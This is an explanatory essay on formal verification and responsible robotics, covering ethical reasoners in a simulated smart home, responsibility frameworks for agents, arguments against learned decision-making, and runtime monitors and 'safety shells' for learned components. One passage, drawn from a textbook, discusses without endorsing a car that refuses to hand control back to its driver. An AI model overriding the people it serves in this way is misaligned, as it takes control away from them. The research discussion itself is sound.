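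One example is a house that saves energy by turning off lights. Having the lights off is worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening but 0 at night, when people are asleep. Turning off a light therefore scores 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening, so the house leaves it on, and 1 + 0 = 1 at night, so the house turns it off.

The team built an agent called JUNO to handle such changes. Each context has a condition, such as "it is night", and a set of changes to make when the condition holds. JUNO works out which contexts apply, updates its values and passes them to an ethical reasoner called HERA, which returns the permissible actions. JUNO then chooses one.

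They tried two ethical theories in a simulated smart home. The utilitarian reasoner adds up the values of an action's consequences and permits only the actions with the highest total. The other reasoner applies Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should be merely a means to someone else's end:

∀p ( means(p) → end(p) )

For every person p, if the action uses p as a means, then at least one of its goals must benefit p.

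Under utilitarian reasoning, the house turns on a games console to quiet noisy children, whether their parent wants to watch television or wrap presents. Under Kantian reasoning, it does so only for the present wrapping, because the children benefit from the presents. But the Kantian principle can only rule out actions. On a quiet evening, it would permit both evacuating the house and turning on a light, so the team used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions.

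They then used AJPF to verify one safety property:

□ ( B fire → ◇ D evacuate )

Here D means that the agent attempts the action. The model checker covered every combination and sequence of contexts, and the property held for both versions. The guarantee applies only if the house detects the fire, and "eventually" sets no deadline.

Slides from AI4Industry (2023) show why such an obvious property is worth checking, using the example of a smart home that would not evacuate. People leaving the house is worth −1 and people being safe is worth 10, so evacuating during a fire in daylight should score 9. But the house follows the principle of double effect, which requires a positive total and also forbids intending any negative consequence. Evacuating means intending people to leave, which has a negative value, so presumably the principle rules it out, even though each number looks reasonable on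 its own. In the 2021 study, the penalty for leaving drops to zero when there is a fire.

Model checking can expose a conflict like this between a machine's values and a requirement, but it can't determine whose values the machine should have or whether the numbers represent them accurately. Dennis and colleagues raised both problems and warned that the same technique could encode unethical behaviour. Dennis and Fisher later argued in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) that collecting values from stakeholders isn't enough to guarantee that an ethical system is correct.

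Both Manchester studies appeared within eight months of the Node's launch. The road-junction study extended work from 2018 and 2020, and the Verifiable Autonomy grant helped fund the ethics study, so neither study came from the Node alone.

### Learned components and standards

The Node's plan included verifying deep learning, but the results that Mousavi and colleagues listed in 2023 don't include a verified neural network. Two of the results do involve learning. The researchers developed ways to learn models of how software behaves, and they used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to make verification more efficient. Neither result establishes that a learned component in a robot is safe. The Node's seminars covered the verification of neural networks and the specification of reinforcement learning, which indicates that its members were interested in these topics.

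Specification is again one obstacle. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that developers often specify machine learning in terms of optimisation and efficiency rather than the qualities that people affected by it need. Their example is a drone that learns to land in gusty wind. Its designers would have to specify what it should do in conditions beyond its training, and nobody had a general way to do that. Abeywickrama and colleagues deliberately left the formal side of such specifications for later.

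The Node's members also helped write two standards for the IEEE, an international engineering body. P7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, who had led the Bristol team in the Verifiable Autonomy project, and Dennis helped write a 2021 paper introducing it. P7009 covers fail-safe design, and Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher co-wrote a paper about its development. Fisher lists the finished version as IEEE 7009-2024, which makes it one of the few results that clearly came after the 2023 overview. Large committees write these standards, so the Node's contribution is hard to measure. Fail-safe design could be especially useful for learned components, because a robot that can stop safely when a component fails depends less on a proof that the component will never fail.

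## What do Fisher and Dennis mean by responsible robotics, and can their approach cover robots that learn?

Proving that a robot follows its safety rules doesn't settle who should be held responsible for harm when the rules are wrong. Fisher worked on that question with roboticists, philosophers, social scientists and others at a September 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The seminar led to *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* by Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025). Fisher is the corresponding author, but Dennis is not among the 31 authors.

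Araiza-Illan and colleagues define responsible robotics as the idea that people who develop, deploy, integrate, use and maintain robots must act responsibly toward everyone affected. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the robot caused the fall, but moral responsibility lies with people, such as those who designed it or chose to run it on a busy pavement.

Fisher and Dennis treat robots separately from other AI because robots have bodies. People can delete an app they dislike, but a robot switched off in a corridor still blocks the way. Robots can also carry cameras into private places. One robot vacuum cleaner filmed a person using the bathroom, and people at the robot company spread the footage on social media, which a proof about the vacuum cleaner's decisions would not have prevented.

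People should also have good reason to believe that a robot works in their interests, which is close to what the Verifiability Node called beneficiality. Araiza-Illan and colleagues add that people, such as a factory's owner and its assembly workers, may disagree about whether a particular robot does.

Their most concrete recommendation is that an independent organisation should check each prototype before release. They list seven checks as a minimum, including tests in normal and abnormal conditions, a review of the code and a review of the risk assessment. Formal verification isn't on the list. They also identify gaps in the field, including these:

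| Gap | Who should fill it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of progress in responsible robotics | Social scientists and standards committees, with industry | Short term |
| Requirements engineering for responsible robotics | Interdisciplinary research teams | Short term |
| Reporting of irresponsible incidents and practices | Legislators, regulators and the profession | Medium term |
| Agreed datasets for training learned components | Engineers, with policy experts, philosophers and citizens | Medium term |
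| Trade-offs between conflicting goals and values | Policy experts and regulators, with others | Long term |
| Clear specifications, and tools for design and verification | Engineers | Less urgent, no date |

Verification ranks surprisingly low, given Fisher's role, although working out the requirements, which must precede verification, ranks near the top. Araiza-Illan and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't cover the law, a large omission when the subject is responsibility.

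### Responsibilities inside the agent

Fisher and Dennis also worked on Computational Agent Responsibility, a project that built responsibilities into the machine. EPSRC funded it at Manchester and Leeds from January 2022 to June 2024, according to the University of Leeds' *Computational Agent Responsibility*. The team considered labels such as "right" and "wrong" too simple to guide high-level decisions. According to the University of Manchester's *Computational Agent Responsibility*, the team aimed to develop a framework of responsibility that is philosophically justifiable and that engineers can implement and verify.

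*Towards Forward Responsibility in Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2023), by Cardoso, Ferrando and colleagues including Dennis and Fisher, describes one version, in which a responsibility is a bundle of related goals. Its example is a domestic robot responsible for safety (locking the front door and looking for trip hazards), cleaning (the bathroom and bedroom) and cooking (including making breakfast). Safety has priority level 2 and the others have level 1, so the robot deals with trip hazards before it cleans the bathroom. The drawback is that a robot with endless safety work would never make breakfast. The paper leaves implementation in a BDI language for later.

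Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2023) proposed a related model in *Prospective Responsibility for Multi-agent Systems*, in which a responsibility can include conditions to maintain and smaller responsibilities, as well as tasks to finish.

The project and the roadmap don't conflict, because they use "responsible" in different senses. The domestic robot is responsible for the front door in the sense that locking it is the robot's job. If the robot leaves the door open and a burglar gets in, the roadmap is about which person should answer for that. The robot's list of priorities may help an investigator, who can see what came first and ask who chose the order. The danger is that a company could use the same list to argue that the robot was responsible, so nobody at the company was. The philosopher Helen Beebee worked on both the project and the roadmap, and the project helped fund the roadmap,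 so the people involved presumably saw no contradiction.

Dennis and Fisher's textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023), describes a harder case, in which a driver in a motorway convoy has handed control to the car and now wants it back, but the car calculates that this will very likely cause an accident. Dennis and Fisher ask whether the car should refuse, and leave the question open. An agent that ranked safety first would refuse. This would move responsibility away from the driver and towards whoever decided that the car could overrule people, though it wouldn't make the car itself morally responsible for what followed.

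The textbook also clearly states Dennis's own position on how to build these machines. Dennis and Fisher argue that engineers, who used to ask what a system does and when, must now also ask why it chooses to do it. They propose the group's usual design, in which a verified agent makes the high-level decisions. Later chapters add monitors that detect when the world departs from the simplified version in the proof, and contracts between components.

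*Verifiable Autonomous Systems* covers learning only briefly. No chapter title mentions it, and the index lists two pages on machine learning in a book of nearly 400. The Verifiable Autonomy project had set out to verify machines that learn skills and plans, but this aim seems to have become less central.

### Fisher's argument against learned decision-making

The textbook argues for putting decisions where people can verify them. Fisher later went further and argued that learned components should not make critical decisions at all. Fisher (2025), in *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, was writing for policymakers about how to protect robotics if the AI boom collapses. His argument has three premises, the second of which he leaves implicit:

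1. Any argument that a learned component is correct is probabilistic, and usually rests on a data distribution that nobody knows.
2. Safety-critical decisions need stronger assurance than that.
3. Engineers can strongly verify the decisions of symbolic components.

He concludes that symbolic components should make all the critical decisions.

An IEEE working group that included Dennis and Fisher had described the same problem a year earlier in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024). The group wrote that verifying behaviour and decisions that depend on opaque AI "remains an unsolved problem" because these systems are large, any assumption about the data is likely to be wrong, and the components keep changing. It didn't conclude that only symbolic components should make critical decisions.

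Fisher's first premise combines two complaints, and the one about unknown data is more serious. Suppose a detector misses 0.05% of pedestrians in clear weather and 5% in fog, and that 1% of the test images show fog. It will miss about 0.1% in testing. At a site where 30% of the images show fog, the same software will miss about 1.5%, fifteen times as many. An engineer who knew how much fog to expect could allow for this, but nobody can list everything that might differ. Farrell and colleagues give the examples of people carrying umbrellas, who may be rare in the training data, and kinds of road furniture that didn't exist when the developers collected that data.

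The objection that the evidence is probabilistic is weaker. Leahy and colleagues' own example of a safety requirement is a rate of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways. Anyone who accepts such a target can't reject evidence merely because it's probabilistic.

It is difficult to show that a fleet has fewer than one accident per million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million accident-free hours, because at exactly one accident per million hours, the chance of driving that long without an accident is e⁻³, or about 5%. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than three years, on public roads, with software that nobody had yet verified. A major update might mean starting again. Leahy and colleagues therefore want engineers to break the target down into requirements for components such as the sensors and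 the control system, as they do for conventional machines.

The third premise is true of the agent's choices, but a verified agent can still act on false beliefs. If a learned detector misses a pedestrian and the agent drives on, the detector's error has in effect determined the critical decision.

Symbolic components also involve a compromise. Farrell and colleagues say they are often easier to understand and verify than learned ones, but typically don't scale as well. They suit jobs where experts can state the rules, such as hospital emergency triage. DAISY, a triage system, applies rules that clinicians specified and leaves the final judgement to a clinician, though its developers have yet to evaluate it with real patients. Rules for a crowded street would be far harder to write. Engineers can restrict a robot to situations its rules cover, but Farrell and colleagues warn that poorly chosen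 limits may make a system safe only because it's no longer meaningfully autonomous.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Some properties of learned components can be proved. One method calculates the range of outputs a neural network can produce from a given range of inputs. Suppose a network has a single unit, which computes 2x − y from two sensor readings and signals an obstacle if the result is above 0.3. If x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the network signals an obstacle for every reading in that range. Testing alone could never establish this, because there are infinitely many such readings. Real networks can have millions of units, and the calculated range tends to widen as the calculation proceeds until it's too wide to show whether the property holds.

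The proof doesn't cover readings outside the range or show that an obstacle is really there. Nobody has a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian", so researchers often prove a weaker property, such as that small changes to a correctly labelled image don't change the network's classification.

The underwater vehicle in Farrell and colleagues' report is a more realistic case. It is based on the BlueROV, a low-cost underwater robot. It follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles, without GPS and in currents that its developers can only partly predict. The developers verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar and parts of the full loop from sensing to movement. They also used reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could reach from a given set of starting states.

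Farrell and colleagues don't give the properties or the range of inputs, and they still list environmental uncertainty and partial observability as open problems. The case is good evidence that engineers can verify something about learned perception in a realistic design, but it doesn't show that the vehicle reliably recognises a pipe.

Other researchers have applied reachability analysis to a learned controller, the kind of component that Fisher would keep away from critical decisions. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022), a BlueROV2 underwater vehicle learned by trial and error to dock in a cage. The researchers checked whether it could reach an unsafe state from particular starting regions, and tried the method on a real vehicle in a tank. They also combined such local results into an estimate of overall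 reliability. That estimate depends on how often the vehicle is in each region, so the problem of the unknown distribution remains.

### Monitors, fallbacks and hybrid systems

If engineers can't prove that a network is right, they can monitor its output. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a way to decide what to monitor for. The researchers first checked the controller as though perception were perfect, which exposed errors unrelated to the network. They then calculated the weakest assumption about the network's output that would keep the system safe. Proving that the network always met this assumption was infeasible, so they proposed monitoring its output while the system runs. This is much like the Manchester group's contracts, except that a monitor replaces the proof for the learned component.

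A robot also needs a safe response when the monitor raises an alarm. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but can't determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. A verified agent seems well suited to making that choice, and the fail-safe design standard that Fisher helped to develop addresses the same need.

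Detecting errors can matter more than reducing them. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two hypothetical systems for locating a car. One is right 99% of the time but never detects its failures. The other is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its failures. The first car relies on a false position 1% of the time, and the second only 0.1%. But the second car has no reliable position almost 10% of the time, so it needs a very good fallback.

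Farrell and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which a learned controller runs the robot and a separate BDI agent acts as a "safety shell" that blocks unsafe actions. This keeps the learned skills while giving engineers a smaller component to verify. In their nuclear inspection example, the safety system must be physically separate from the control system. The shell would also need its own source of beliefs, because if it relied on the same camera network as the controller, neither would detect a person the cameras missed.

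Some evidence suggests that explicit checks help. *GURU* (2026) describes a system for mission-critical engineering and operations in which a symbolic rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits before the system carries it out. When the developers removed the symbolic layer, compliance fell by thirteen points. The effect is substantial, but it was measured rather than proved, and it doesn't show that the rules cover every danger.

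Neuro-symbolic systems combine learning with explicit rules. Fisher wrote that they could benefit robotics "without any drawbacks of purely data-driven AI". This is too optimistic, because the learned part still depends on its training data. Farrell and colleagues, whose workshop Fisher attended, say that reliability problems remain and that certified neuro-symbolic autonomy is at least 20 years away.

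### More capable AI and inspection robots

Fisher also made a wider claim, that AI's practical uses appear limited to recognising and generating patterns. Results from 2026 have made this out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, a month before Fisher's article. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

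*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) describes an early evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, outperformed specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks without extra training for the tasks.

Fisher's narrower argument still holds, because it never depended on AI being weak. A higher score means fewer errors on the test projects, but an engineer can't use it to predict what the model will do in a situation unlike them. Following Fisher's advice to use a rule-based decision-maker limited a robot very little when learned systems could do little beyond labelling images, but it may now limit the robot a good deal.

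Grid Robotics proposes roughly the reverse of Fisher's arrangement. A foundation model, a large general-purpose model like GPT-6 Astra, interprets the request, chooses the robot's actions and checks the results. If the robot tries to pick up a cup and the camera shows the cup still on the shelf, the model tries a different grasp. A separate monitor with preset safety rules can stop the robot without waiting for the model. The monitor is similar to a safety shell, but the model does all the other checks itself.

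Researchers have already tried foundation models in underwater monitoring robots. In *DREAM* (2025), a model that handles images and text guided a vehicle around a shipwreck. On its own, the model covered 60% of the wreck and sometimes drifted outside the boundary. With the researchers' framework added, the vehicle covered the whole wreck without collisions, in 27.5% fewer steps. *CORAL* (2026) adds a geometric check, before the vehicle moves, on each target the model picks. The researchers tested this system in a pool less than four metres across, with oyster shells to survey and floating balls as obstacles.

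Such checks govern where a robot goes, but in an inspection the most safety-critical output may be the robot's judgement of what it sees. For example, a robot checking drums in a nuclear store for corrosion could have a verified agent that visits every drum, keeps a safe distance and returns on time, but a vision model that mistakes corrosion for a shadow and reports the drum as sound. A safety shell would have nothing to block, because the robot has broken none of its movement rules. Fisher's division of labour doesn't help much either, because pattern recognition is one of the jobs he considers learned AI useful for.

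The nuclear inspection robot in Farrell and colleagues' report has the more cautious role of collecting high-quality images for later analysis. An operator who wanted the robot to judge the drums itself could measure how often it misses known defects under the site's own conditions, and have people re-examine some of the drums it passes. The operator would also need to control changes to the model. The vehicle in *CORAL* queries a cloud model that the supplier might update after the operator has finished testing. Araiza-Illan and colleagues recommend that any change in remote software be accountable and verifiable, and that designers rule out changes that carry risks.
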